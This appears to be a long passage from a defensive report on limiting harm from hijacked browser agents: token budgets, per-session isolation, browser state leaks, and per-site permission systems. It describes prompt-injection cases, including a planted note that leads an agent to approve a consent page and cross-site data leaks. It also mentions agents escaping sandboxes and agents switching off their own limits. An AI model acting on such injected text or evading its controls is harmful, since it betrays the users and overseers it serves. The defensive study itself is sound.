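Chen and colleagues built progress checks into the whole task. Their host divides each task into subtasks in advance, and the agent can't add new ones. Each subtask has a list of permitted tools and a completion test, which the host runs against the business's own records, such as an order database. The host unlocks the next subtask only after the test passes. It then passes on a short set of facts instead of the full conversation, which also avoids paying for old tool results again in later subtasks.

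Each subtask gets a token budget once. The researchers set its size from legitimate runs, separately for each model and kind of business. They took the 95th percentile of token use across the most demanding subtask of each training task, added a correction for tasks this figure would have underestimated, and added a 2% margin. The correction can rest on very little data. With only 23 airline training tasks, their formula bases it on the single most underestimated task.

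The host also prevents the mid-call budget overruns that Ye and Tan observed. Before each call, the host reserves the most the call could use, which is the full request plus the longest permitted answer. Afterwards it deducts the amount actually used and returns the rest to the budget.

Because the host reserves tokens before each call, a budget has to be larger than the number of tokens the work uses. Suppose a subtask takes two calls and the first uses 5,000 tokens. The second has a 6,000-token request and a 16,000-token answer limit, so the host reserves 22,000 tokens, although the answer is only 1,000 tokens long. The subtask uses 12,000 tokens but needs a budget of 27,000, so a budget based only on past consumption would have blocked it.

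Khan's *Token Budgets* (2026) describes two ways such accounting can fail. Some reasoning models produce hidden text that the provider charges for but the answer limit doesn't cover, so the reservation may be too small. Several helper agents can also check the same balance before any of them has deducted from it. In Khan's test, this led the agents to exceed the cap in all 30 runs, but they never exceeded it when a counter handled one request at a time. Chen and colleagues' host also updates its accounts one request at a time, but they assume that the provider enforces the answer limit.

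The design was tested on 127 test tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests for an airline, a shop, a telephone company and a bank, along with a few practice tasks. Without an attack, agents using Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded on 76% of tasks both with and without the budgets, while agents using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded on 86% with budgets and 83% without. The budgets changed token use by less than 2% for either model.

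This is good evidence that budgets need not interfere with routine work. But the agents without budgets followed the same fixed plan of subtasks, so the experiment doesn't measure any harm the plan itself does to that work. It also can't show how the budgets would work for a request that fits none of the plans.

### Tokens saved and tasks lost under attack

Chen and colleagues then tried three attacks at four levels each. The first inserted padded messages of 128 KiB into the conversation up to four times, the second enlarged a tool result to as much as 512 KiB, and the third answered up to four tool calls with false timeout errors. The table shows the highest level of each attack.

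| Attack | Qwen tokens without budgets | Qwen tokens with budgets | Saving with Qwen | Change in Qwen's success rate | Saving with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded messages | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | −14 points | About 14% |
| Oversized tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | −3 points | About 74% |
| False errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | +5 points | About 8% |

Budgets reduced consumption most in the attacks that raised it most. An oversized tool result raised Qwen's consumption to five times its normal level without budgets, but by only about 17% with them. False errors mainly harmed the agent's work, which a spending limit does little to protect. They reduced the success rate of the agent without budgets from 76% to 43%, but raised its consumption by only about a fifth, so there was little for budgets to save.

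Under the strongest padding attack, agents with budgets succeeded on 43% of tasks and agents without them on 57%. With 127 tasks, this 14-point gap is probably real, but gaps of three or five points could easily be chance. DeepSeek agents with budgets also succeeded less often than those without at the highest level of all three attacks.

When an agent reached its limit, the host could rebuild the conversation from verified facts, leave out the suspect content and let the agent try again. The host reserved 10% of the total budget for this, never refilled the reserve and allowed at most three attempts per task. Success would have been much lower if the host had only stopped the agent.

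| Attack, all four levels | Success with recovery | Success without recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Padded messages | 58% | 21% |
| Oversized tool result | 64% | 23% |
| False errors | 55% | 31% |

Without recovery, the budgets would have given an attacker an easy way to disrupt the business. Only 21% of tasks succeeded under the padding attack, compared with 57% for the agent without budgets at the attack's highest level. Recovery closed most of that gap and used less than 40% of the reserve on average. The three-attempt limit may explain why the strongest padding attack still did so much damage, since four padded messages could cause more interruptions than the host was allowed to repair.

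### Why some limits cost less than others

A limit set well above what normal work needs causes few false interruptions, but one closer to that level contains attacks better. The host can get both benefits only when it can predict how much normal work needs. Customer-service requests are repetitive, and Chen and colleagues had 354 training tasks to learn from. The furniture maker could probably set a reasonable budget for paying an invoice after a few dozen invoices, but it would have little basis for budgeting a search for a new oak supplier.

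Predictions of normal use also go out of date, so a firm has to measure it again when it switches models or gives its agent longer jobs. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of long desktop and web tasks, took an average of 318 tool calls with Claude Opus 4.7, compared with about 30 in the benchmark's first version. GPT-5.5 needed about 150 calls on the same tasks. With these two models, a task cost between about $25 and $36 on average, so Zhang and colleagues' $0.10 cap would end one almost immediately.

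Limits that adapt to the session rely less on predicting what a task will need. The growth limit compares each request with the previous one and with the first, so nobody has to know in advance how many steps the task will take. An attacker can stay below it by growing the conversation slowly, so Zhang and colleagues kept the fixed limits as well.

Progress checks help most with long tasks, but someone other than the agent has to judge the progress. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading agents to estimate during a task how much more budget they would need. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents were only slightly more likely to estimate well. An attacker could make an agent even more optimistic by planting false signs of progress in a tool's output.

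For the furniture maker, the host could check whether the accounting service lists an invoice as paid, but no similar record shows whether a search for an oak supplier is going well. Even a passed check may be weak evidence of security. If the host looks only for a payment of the right amount, it will count an agent that pays the attacker instead of the supplier as having made progress.

### Limits on browser agents

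No published experiment appears to have tested browser agents under attack both with and without an action limit. The closest measurements come from studies that limited the number of actions for other reasons and did not include an attacker.

In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) allowed six agents at most 40 actions per task. Each agent attempted 519 tasks on ordinary copies of seven websites and again on deliberately faulty copies, where a page might, for example, show a change as saved when it was not. The cap ended only 27 of 3,114 runs (0.87%) on the ordinary sites and the same number on the faulty ones.

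Yin and colleagues repeated 36 failed runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 had reached the cap of 40 actions, this time allowing 60, and 28 failed again. The cap of 40 therefore made little difference on these tasks, partly because agents often stopped too early to reach it. In three quarters of the failures on the faulty sites, the agent declared the task finished when a required change was missing.

Step limits can block more legitimate work when tasks are longer. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a browser agent that looks up facts on live websites. Raising its limit from 40 to 80 steps increased the number of tasks it solved from at most one of eight to four, two of which needed more than 40 steps. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a limit that barely affects one set of tasks can greatly reduce the number solved in another.

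To prevent endless scrolling, Han's agent also had a rule that ended a task after ten scrolls in a row. The rule stopped the agent while it was reading a long table. Han changed the rule to apply only if the page had also stopped changing, and two of the three affected tasks then succeeded. Zhang and colleagues changed their turn limit in a similar way, and both rules now require a second sign of trouble before interrupting an agent.

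A second sign, a lack of visible change on the page, isn't always reliable. Han tried ending a task after six steps without any change, but this stopped one task that would have succeeded and rescued none, so he removed the rule. Telling the model that nothing had changed was no better. In ten tasks where the agent was stuck in a loop, it acknowledged the message, repeated the action anyway, and used all 400 available steps. Han concluded that the software carrying out the actions has to enforce the limits.

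Counting steps can also understate how much an agent does. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 could request several actions at once, and it averaged 482 tool calls in 103 steps. A limit of 100 steps would allow such an agent about 470 actions, so a host that wants to contain repeated harm should count actions instead.

### Who uses such limits?

Agents can overspend without an attacker. Khan collected 63 confirmed incidents from 21 agent frameworks between 2023 and 2026, and notes that a single retry loop can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Because he looked for such cases, the collection doesn't show how often they happen.

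Zhang and colleagues searched for safeguards in 3,830 public code repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Only 71, or 1.9%, contained code that resembled any of the four kinds of limit. Of these, 67 had just one kind, and none had all four. The search relied on patterns in the code, but a manual check of 20 repositories with apparent safeguards and 20 without found no errors.

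The low figure doesn't mean that 98% of agents run without limits. The repositories contain tool servers and the software that connects to them, whereas Zhang and colleagues argue that the host should enforce the limits. Ye and Tan also found that all eight agent toolkits they compared could at least cap the number of steps. A firm should still not expect its tools to limit themselves, because an attacker who controls the tool server can remove any limit in its code.

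## What does a separate browser and machine for each session protect, and what does it cost?

Rate limits and budgets restrict how much a compromised agent can do, while session isolation restricts what it can reach. A firm can isolate a session with four layers, each of which protects something different and can be used without the others: a fresh conversation with the model, a fresh browser profile, a container or microVM around the browser, and a restricted network around the machine.

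### What each layer separates

A fresh conversation gives the model the new task without any text from earlier sessions. If hidden instructions took over the furniture maker's agent on Monday, they are no longer in the model's input on Tuesday, unless the agent saved them in its memory. But the agent still works in the same browser with the same logins.

A browser profile stores data such as cookies, saved passwords and permissions. With a fresh profile, the agent starts logged out of every site and can use only the accounts somebody logs in to during the session. This mainly limits how far an attack can spread between accounts. A prompt injection on a timber merchant's page can't make the agent pay from the firm's bank account if nobody has logged in to the bank in that browser.

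A container separates the browser from the rest of the computer. Programs need the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or connect to a network. The kernel shows the programs in a container only that container's own files and processes, so a compromised agent can't read the manager's documents unless someone has made them available inside the container. But all containers on a computer share one kernel, so, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out, a kernel bug affects all of them. A program called gVisor reduces this risk by acting as a second kernel that handles the container's requests before they reach the real one.

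A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and the processor isolates its memory from the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside still has to break out of the virtual machine. According to *Tide* (2026), companies that host agents for many customers now run each agent in its own microVM because they consider a shared kernel too weak a boundary between customers. Gemini browses in microVMs by default, according to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*.

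On these hosted platforms, the microVM often contains both the browser and the software that calls the model and carries out its actions. If the agent can run commands there, an injection might make it tamper with that software and switch off its own limits. Spending caps and action counters are therefore safer outside the microVM.

A separate kernel adds little protection against many prompt injections. An agent tricked into paying a false invoice uses the bank's ordinary payment page, which works just as well from inside a microVM. The separate kernel matters when the agent can run commands, when a web page exploits a flaw in the browser, or when strangers share the server.

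A restricted network limits which addresses the session can contact. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written for coding agents, treats this limit as mandatory because it can stop a compromised agent from sending files to an attacker's server or giving the attacker remote control. It is the only layer that can still prevent a leak after the agent has obtained a secret. NVIDIA recommends permitting only a short list of addresses and restricting the lookups that turn site names into numerical addresses, since an attacker can hide data in those lookups.

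Such a list suits browser agents less well than coding agents. A session that pays invoices may need only the bank and the accounting service, but a search for a new oak supplier could lead to any site. Even a short list leaves a gap if a permitted site can be used to send messages. For example, an agent with access to the firm's e-mail can send a password to the attacker.

| Layer | What it keeps apart | Harm it mainly limits | What a compromised agent can still do |
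|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | The new task and text from earlier sessions | Persistence | Use everything the browser is logged in to |
| Fresh browser profile | Logins and site data of different sessions | Spread between accounts, persistence | Misuse the accounts this session logs in to |
| Container | The session's files and programs and those of the computer | Spread to the computer | Exploit the shared kernel, misuse accounts |
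| MicroVM | The same, and also the kernels | Spread to the computer and to other customers | Misuse accounts |
| Restricted network | The session and all addresses it doesn't need | Leaks, spread to other machines | Send data through a permitted site |

None of these layers counts the agent's actions, so they reduce repeated harm only if they remove the ability to take a harmful action altogether, for example by keeping the e-mail login out of a session.

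AI agents escaped from sandboxes (isolated environments such as containers and microVMs) in 2026, so a firm shouldn't rely on the word "sandboxed" in a product description. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder, argues that the configuration matters more than the label. It describes a public scale for rating sandboxes, on which a rule that programs inside the sandbox can ignore gets one of the lowest scores. Designs that keep the protected thing outside the sandbox get the highest score. The scale's ratings of 26 products are based mostly on documentation rather than tests.

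For the furniture maker, this means giving a session the bank password, the office files or access to the office network only when it needs them, so that an agent that escapes has less to find. NVIDIA also advises blocking changes to the agent's own configuration files, even when the user approves them, because commands in those files often run outside the sandbox.

### What a browser remembers

Browsers store much more than cookies because their designers assumed that one person would use the same profile for years. Most of the stored state in the following table comes from *Browser Agent Session Bleed*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co. The permissions come from attacks by Shapira and colleagues.

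| Browser state | What it can contain |
|---|---|
| Cookies | Proof that the visitor has logged in |
| Site storage | Data that sites save in the browser, sometimes including login tokens |
| Service workers and their caches | Background scripts installed by sites, and saved copies of pages, including pages seen while logged in |
| Browser cache | Copies of pages and files, kept to make sites load faster |
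| Downloads | Invoices, bank statements and other documents |
| Autofill and saved passwords | Names, addresses, payment cards and logins |
| Extension storage | The state of a password manager or a company login tool |
| Permissions | Sites' access to the camera and microphone |

Suppose the furniture maker's agent checks the accounts in the morning. The accounting service saves a login token in site storage, and the agent downloads a bank statement. At noon the host deletes the cookies and reuses the browser for a new session, in which the agent looks for oak suppliers. A prompt injection on a supplier's site causes the agent to open the accounting service. The token is still in site storage, so the agent is logged in, even though its new task doesn't involve the accounts. The bank statement is also still in the downloads folder.

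A service worker can cause a subtler leak by answering a page request from its saved copies without contacting the site. The agent may then see a page from the earlier session even though the site would now require a login.

These leaks are hard to notice. The blog post describes a service that reuses its browsers and opens a customer database as the wrong user, while the log records only that the page loaded and the click worked. The post also claims that most home-made clean-up routines delete cookies and site storage but miss the rest. It gives no data, but the mechanism is plausible because a routine that deletes items one by one will miss any its author forgot.

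Discarding the whole profile and creating a new one is more reliable. Playwright, a widely used tool for controlling browsers, offers "contexts" that work like separate profiles inside one running browser. They are quick to create, but they protect only if the host destroys the context after each session. A host that reuses contexts from a pool has the same leaks as before.

Operators may also want to share browsers between agents to save money. In *TrEnv-X*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2025) let several agents use one browser at the same time. Together with other changes, this reduced memory use by up to 61% compared with an existing platform. They warn that agents sharing a browser could see each other's cookies, and they limited the method to agents that handle no sensitive data.

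### Isolation at the furniture maker

The firm's agent runs as an extension in the manager's own browser, so a new session gives it a fresh conversation at most. It can still reach the bank, inbox, supplier shops and accounting service. The cheapest improvement is a separate browser profile for the agent. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends a profile that contains only the accounts the task requires, with no unlocked personal password manager, no unrelated tabs and a controlled folder for downloads. It warns that a private browsing window doesn't isolate accounts if the extension and the logins are still available there.

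If the firm switched to an agent with a clean browser on the manager's computer, each session could start without logins. The agent would still have access to local files, such as the customer list and old contracts. A container or microVM would remove that access, except to any folder the manager chose to share.

A remote browser keeps the agent away from the manager's computer. Browserbase's *Your AI browser is one malicious &lt;div&gt; away from going rogue* describes a service that gives each session its own virtual machine on a separate network and destroys the machine afterwards. Browserbase is describing its own product and gives no measurements. Other remote services keep the user's logins for later sessions, so they protect the firm's accounts little better than the extension does, even if each session runs on a new machine.

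### Misuse of logged-in accounts

An agent that pays invoices needs access to the bank. Once the manager has logged in, the bank treats every request from that browser as the manager's, so a prompt injection can make the agent pay the wrong person. A new browser profile, a microVM with its own kernel and a network limited to the bank and the inbox wouldn't prevent this, because the session is set up to allow payments.

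*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) gives an example with two websites. A user asks an agent to read an update about a billing export and summarise the next steps. An attacker has added a note to the page saying that the export is blocked until someone clears an access review. The note links to a consent page on another site and tells the agent to choose the default positive option. By following the note, the agent authorises access that the user's task never mentioned.

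The agent reads an instruction on one site and carries it out on another, where the user is logged in. The browser's barriers between sites don't prevent this, because no script crosses them.

Browsing logged out whenever the task allows it can reduce such misuse. The search for an oak supplier, for example, needs no accounts. In a remote browser, staying logged out rules out five of the nine payloads that Shapira and colleagues list, but the agent can still return false information. If it passes its findings to a logged-in session as free text, it may also pass on the attacker's instructions. A host could reduce that risk by passing on only fixed fields, such as a company name, a price and a telephone number.

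For tasks that need a login, separate accounts with fewer rights help. Some banks let customers add a user who can prepare payments but not release them, and an accounting service may offer read-only access. The firm could also give the agent a mailbox that receives orders but not password-reset messages, so that an attacker who controlled it couldn't use it to reset the passwords of other accounts. Like a bank's transfer limit, these restrictions hold even if the attacker logs in with the agent's password from elsewhere.

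But a small supplier's shop may offer only one kind of account, and every restriction also limits what the agent can do for the manager. The handbook suggests using test accounts instead of real ones where possible, which suits software developers better than a firm that has invoices to pay.

A third measure is to keep passwords where the model can't see them. With the user's permission, Google's password manager can fill a saved login into the sign-in field, on sites the user has approved, without showing it to the model. NVIDIA likewise recommends supplying secrets from outside the agent. Checking the site is essential because hiding the password from the model doesn't keep it from being entered on the wrong page. Mudryi and colleagues showed that Browser Use hid passwords from its model, but its host still inserted the real ones on an attacker's page.

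Hidden credentials prevent the agent from leaking the password, so the attacker can't use it later from another computer. They don't protect the account during the session, because after login the browser identifies itself with a cookie and the agent can make payments without the password.

### Start-up time, memory and throughput

*Nanvix* (2026) measured how long different kinds of isolation take to start. Using a tiny web server as the test program, it timed the interval from the first request to the first response, including network setup. A separate test started a new sandbox for each request to measure how many a single server could launch per second.

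| Isolation | Median start | Median start from a saved snapshot | New sandboxes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program, no sandbox | 3 ms | not tested | 4,310 |
| gVisor | 161 ms | not tested | 9 |
| Firecracker microVM | 1,055 ms | 69 ms | 43 |

A server can skip most of the start-up work by using a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine that has already started. With a snapshot, a microVM started faster than gVisor. gVisor also created far fewer sandboxes per second than its short start-up time suggests, and one start in a hundred took longer than a second. The paper presents a rival system, also called Nanvix, which did better than both, so the paper's choice of test may favour that kind of design.

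The comparison doesn't include ordinary containers. Huang, Ma and colleagues broke down a container's start-up time into parts: 80 milliseconds to 10 seconds for the network, 10 to 800 milliseconds for the file system, and 30 to 400 milliseconds for the controls on processor and memory use. That adds up to about an eighth of a second on a quiet server before the program itself loads, but it can exceed ten seconds on a busy one. A container therefore isn't always much faster to start than a microVM, and server load can matter more than the choice between them.

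These delays are small compared with the time an agent takes to finish a task. The agent in *Building Browser Agents* (2025) took an average of 6.8 seconds per step and completed a price comparison and checkout in 3.4 minutes. A one-second start would have added about 0.5% to that time. The blog post on browser state gives an unsourced figure of eight seconds to start a fresh browser, which would have added 4%.

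The startup delay is more annoying for a user who is waiting for the first response, so services reuse browsers that are already running. They could prevent state from leaking between sessions by keeping a few unused browsers ready and discarding each one after a single session, though the waiting browsers would take up memory.

Isolation slows a running session very little. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that running a healthcare system's agents under gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Sequential file reads were 20 to 40% slower, but the agents spent little of their time on them.

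Memory is the larger overhead. Huang, Ma and colleagues ran six agents in Firecracker microVMs. A shopping agent with a browser needed 1,080 MB and an agent that summarised blogs needed 1,246 MB, compared with 74 to 199 MB for three simple agents without a browser. The 32 GiB server from the Nanvix test could start about 30 empty microVMs in under a second, but about 30 browser sessions, at roughly 1.1 GB each, would fill its memory.

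Part of this overhead comes from the microVM rather than the browser. When the blog agent read a file, the kernels inside and outside the microVM each kept a copy in memory. Each set of copies took about 500 MB. In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduced peak memory use by 40% in a test by letting microVMs share one copy of read-only files.

DeepSeek runs several clusters of this system to train and evaluate its models. One cluster of nearly 160 servers handles about three million sandboxes a day, which shows that creating a new one for every session is practical on a large scale. A single server has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs at once without trouble. This suggests that a microVM needs roughly four times the capacity of a container, though neither figure is a measured maximum. A server can run this many sandboxes because agents spend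 most of their time waiting for the model. About 90% of the sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested.

Keeping a sandbox open while its agent waits saves the time needed to rebuild it but uses memory. Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *TenonAgent*, compared keeping the sandbox open with rebuilding it, using coding and data-analysis tasks. Keeping it open was faster with one agent, but with twenty agents on the same machine, the idle sandboxes used so much memory that the advantage disappeared.

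For a small firm, the computing bill is minor. The shopping agent ran for 141 seconds with 1,080 MB of memory, which costs about a quarter of a cent at the Amazon price that Huang, Ma and colleagues quote. The machine still made up as much as 42% of the total cost for some agents, because the model was also cheap.

### Logins and lost preferences

A fresh profile has no saved logins, so somebody has to sign in again. The furniture maker's agent uses five services. If the manager needs 40 seconds for each login, including a code from a phone, a session that uses all five takes over three minutes of the manager's time. Ten such sessions a day would take more than half an hour, far more than any microVM adds. Logging in only to the two services needed for an invoice would reduce this to about 13 minutes.

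These figures are illustrative. Google says its agent hands the browser to the user at a sign-in page and continues afterwards, but doesn't report how often this happens or how long it takes. Google also lets users keep logins in the remote browser and clear them when they choose, which avoids repeated sign-ins but leaves sessions less isolated from each other.

Frequent login prompts may also weaken security. NVIDIA warns that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions start to approve them without reading them. The same could happen with login codes. A manager who confirms 50 logins a day on a phone is less likely to notice one that an attacker started.

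Lost preferences are a smaller nuisance. The agent may have to set the delivery address or language again in a supplier's shop, and respond to cookie prompts again on every site. These few extra steps count towards its budget. The host can avoid most of them by starting every session from a prepared profile that contains such settings but no logins.

### Bot checks

A fresh profile can also make a legitimate agent look suspicious. Many websites try to keep out bots, and some judge visitors by their browser's history. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) built login pages with common bot checks and tested four agents on them. One check was Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which gives each visit a score between 0 and 1 instead of showing a puzzle. By default, a score of 0.5 is enough to pass.

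| Browser profile | reCAPTCHA v3, attempts admitted per agent | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| Private window | 0 of 20 | 0.1 |
| New profile with a new Google account | 0 of 20 | 0.1 |
| Long-used profile with an established Google account | 18 to 20 of 20 | 0.7 to 1.0 |

All four agents showed the same pattern, and the few failures with the long-used profile occurred because the agent didn't finish the login. The check therefore favoured the history that session isolation deletes. A real site may react less harshly to a low score, for instance by e-mailing a code instead of refusing the visitor.

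Three of the agents passed Cloudflare's Turnstile, another bot check, in an ordinary Chrome browser even with a fresh profile, and the fourth failed with every profile. But reCAPTCHA v3 is much more common. Ousat and colleagues looked for four well-known bot checks on the front pages of about 350,000 popular sites and found at least one on 10% of them. The true share is probably higher, since sites often put such checks only on login or checkout pages. Two thirds of the sites where they found a check used reCAPTCHA v3.

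*Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) found that automated browsers ran into soft blocks on 7 to 15% of 10,000 websites, depending on the browser's configuration. In a soft block, a site responds but withholds its normal page. Bot detection caused 82% of the blocks. These browsers were collecting research data with no AI agent in control, and the study had no human visitors for comparison. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that Amazon and the Cambridge Dictionary now sometimes deny access to AI agents as well, or show them a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from machines).

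Agents respond to CAPTCHAs differently. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports that Claude's Chrome agent refused to solve one type of CAPTCHA in 20 separate attempts, so the task ended unless a person stepped in. Another agent, Skyvern, sometimes kept reloading the page or tried to create an account with made-up details. A rate limit would treat this much like an endless loop planted by an attacker, so a bot check can also cause a false interruption.

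The furniture maker could compromise by keeping a separate, long-lived profile for each service and loading only those the task needs. The bank would then recognise the browser, the shops would remember the delivery address, and an injection in a shop session still couldn't reach the bank. Bot checks might also cause fewer problems as each profile builds up a history, though Ousat and colleagues didn't test how long that takes. But anything an attacker leaves in a profile will still be there the next time the host loads it.

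## Can one session be divided further, by website or by tool?

The furniture maker can give each task its own session, but many tasks need several logged-in sites at once. To restock oak, the agent might read the workshop's request in the inbox, place an order in a supplier's shop and enter the cost in the accounting service. A fresh profile or a microVM isolates this session from the others, but a hidden instruction on the supplier's page can still direct the agent to the inbox within the same session.

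### How browsers keep websites apart

Browsers already enforce a same-origin policy, which stops code on one site from reading another site's data. A script on the supplier's page, for example, can't read an inbox that is open in the next tab. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, define an origin as the combination of an address's scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. All three have to match, so even the http and https versions of a page have different origins. The policy doesn't restrict people, so the manager can still copy a delivery address from an e-mail and paste it into a shop's website.

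The policy doesn't stop an agent from doing the same copying automatically. Text from every page the agent has read stays in its conversation, so it can type a code from the inbox into a supplier's form several steps later.

Wang and colleagues tested how easily an attacker can exploit this. An agent handled private data on one site, then visited a second site where the attacker had planted a request for that data. OpenAI's browser ChatGPT Atlas wrote the exact data into the attacker's page in about two thirds of 150 runs, and in 12 of the 15 runs in which the data came from an e-mail account. BrowserOS, an open-source browser, sometimes leaked data without an attacker. When one site's page was embedded in another's and the user asked for a written summary of the whole page, BrowserOS copied the private data from one site to the other every time.

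The proposed remedy, SOPGuard, records the origin of everything the agent reads and asks the user for permission before the agent writes any of it to a different origin. In BrowserOS, this stopped the leaks in the benchmark without a measurable loss of task success, though tasks took 2 to 6% longer. But tasks that use several sites often need such copying, so SOPGuard also asks the user about legitimate work.

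### A separate model for each app

IsolateGPT, an earlier design by Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), divides an agent by tool. They built it for chat assistants with third-party apps rather than for browser agents. In those assistants, apps usually shared one model and one conversation, so an instruction in an e-mail could make the model fetch files from the user's cloud drive. IsolateGPT gives each app its own copy of the model, its own memory and its own process. The apps can communicate only through a central program, the hub.

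Suppose the manager asks the assistant to e-mail a price list that is stored in the cloud drive:

1. The hub works out from the manager's request which apps the task needs. It starts the e-mail app and, with the manager's permission, passes on the data the app requires.
2. The e-mail app asks the hub for help with fetching a file, and the hub replies with the format that such a request must follow.
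3. The e-mail app sends its request in that format. Ordinary code checks the format, and the hub asks the manager for permission.
4. The hub forwards the request to the cloud drive app and returns the file in the same way, again with permission.

If a request doesn't fit the hub's original plan, the permission window includes a warning. A malicious e-mail can still take over the e-mail app's model, but that model has no direct access to the cloud drive.

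Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on assistants that used GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission window that always showed a warning, and they could succeed only if the user approved. Protection against these remaining attacks therefore depends on how carefully users read the warnings, which the experiment didn't measure.

The assistants completed the same number of test queries with and without isolation. Wu and colleagues report that isolation added less than 30% to the response time for 78 of 103 queries (75.73%). However, 62 of those queries needed one app or none, so there was little to isolate. With isolation, the average response time rose from 30 to 65 seconds for queries that used several apps, and from 25 to 49 seconds for queries in which apps had to work together. These times exclude how long users would take to respond to permission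 requests, because the test granted every permission automatically. In a sample of the queries, isolation raised model costs by 85%.

The design doesn't transfer directly to browser agents, because the browser is a single tool that reaches every site. A browser version would need a separate model for each website, and more of the furniture maker's tasks would then resemble the slow queries than the fast ones.

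### Rules for what the agent may do on each site

Restricting a browser agent's clicks is as awkward as counting them, because the host can't easily tell what a click will do. Blocking particular steps doesn't work well either. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) forbade an agent to open the news site Hacker News directly, but it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

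The ceLLMate system checks the requests that the browser sends to websites. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser usually has to send a request to the site's server before anything changes in the user's account, and the request shows what the change is. On the code-hosting site GitLab, for example, a certain kind of request to one address adds a login key to the account.

ceLLMate needs an "agent sitemap" to interpret requests, which matches a site's requests to actions such as "view cart" or "place order". The site's developers, or somebody else the user trusts, also write rules for these actions. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or allow it under a condition, such as a maximum price. A limit of $50 per order would still permit two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count orders.

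Before the agent starts, a language model chooses the sites and the smallest set of rules the task requires. The model receives only the user's request and the descriptions of the rules, so a malicious web page can't influence the choice. The user confirms the rules, which then stay fixed for the session. A browser extension blocks everything the rules don't allow.

In tests with 209 tasks, leading models from late 2025 chose exactly the right rules 94 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of site. They were less reliable when a rule also needed a value, such as a spending limit, and got both the rules and the values right 81 to 97% of the time on 32 such shopping tasks. Some mistakes gave the agent unnecessary rights, while others would have stopped the task. In one case, the model let the agent create a list but not rename it, although the user had asked for both.

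Meng and colleagues did not run complete tasks with and without ceLLMate, so its effect on task success is unknown. They did measure the delay it adds to a series of 11 page visits on GitLab, which took 13.9 seconds without ceLLMate, 14.9 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.0 seconds with 300 entries. This increase of 7 to 15% is small compared with the time an agent waits for its model.

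The ceLLMate extension was tested against an attacker assumed to have full control of the agent. It blocked all 12 scripted attacks on GitLab, which included deleting a project. Each attack needed an action that the rules prohibited, so the test confirms that the extension enforces its rules but doesn't cover attacks that use only permitted actions.

The main practical obstacle is that somebody has to write the sitemaps, as Meng and colleagues did for GitLab. If a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the agent keeps its usual access to the actions the sitemap misses. The system also refuses requests that don't name a site, so the manager couldn't simply ask the agent to find a new oak supplier.

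### Chrome's list of relevant sites

Google's approach doesn't need websites to cooperate. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of sites that Chrome is meant to keep for each task. The agent can only read sites on the first list, but it can also click and type on sites on the second. When the agent's model proposes a site, a separate "gating function" checks whether the site is relevant to the task. This function has no access to web content, so instructions planted in a page can't reach it directly.

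Chrome applies a similar check when the agent or a page tries to move to a new site. When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome allows only known public addresses, which makes it harder to leak data through an address. The agent asks the user before it opens a banking site, and it is supposed to ask before it buys something or sends a message.

The first version kept only the list of sites where the agent can both read and act. A compromised agent can reach an account unrelated to the task if the gating function allows too much, but the agent can't open a site it needs if the function allows too little. Parker expects to adjust this balance as people use the feature, but gives no figures for either kind of error or for delays.

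Chrome also hides from the agent any embedded frames that come from unrelated sites, such as advertisements. This misses some outside content, because other companies' scripts often write text directly into the main page. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) examined 1,270 real web pages and found that the browser's usual method attributed 58.7% of such outside content to the site itself. An agent that trusts the site's own text would therefore trust much of this content too.

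### Dividing the page itself

A supplier's page can contain its own prices, a stranger's review and the firm's saved card details, all from the same origin. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduced SPIDES in October to protect parts of such a page separately. Website operators label each part to show whether they vouch for it and which sites may receive it. The user lists the sites whose labels the host should trust.

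The host replaces private text, and text that nobody vouches for, with placeholders before the model sees the page. The agent can ask a second model, which has no tools, about the hidden text, and the host hides the answer behind another placeholder. The agent can also reveal the text to itself, but if the operator doesn't vouch for that text, the host then assumes that an attacker may control the agent. From that point, the agent needs the user's approval to click or submit anything on a site where the user might have an account. It also needs approval to send private data to a site that the labels don't permit.

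Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 simulated websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, and repeated every test five times. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed when there was no attack.

| Model | Without a defence | With SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
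| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

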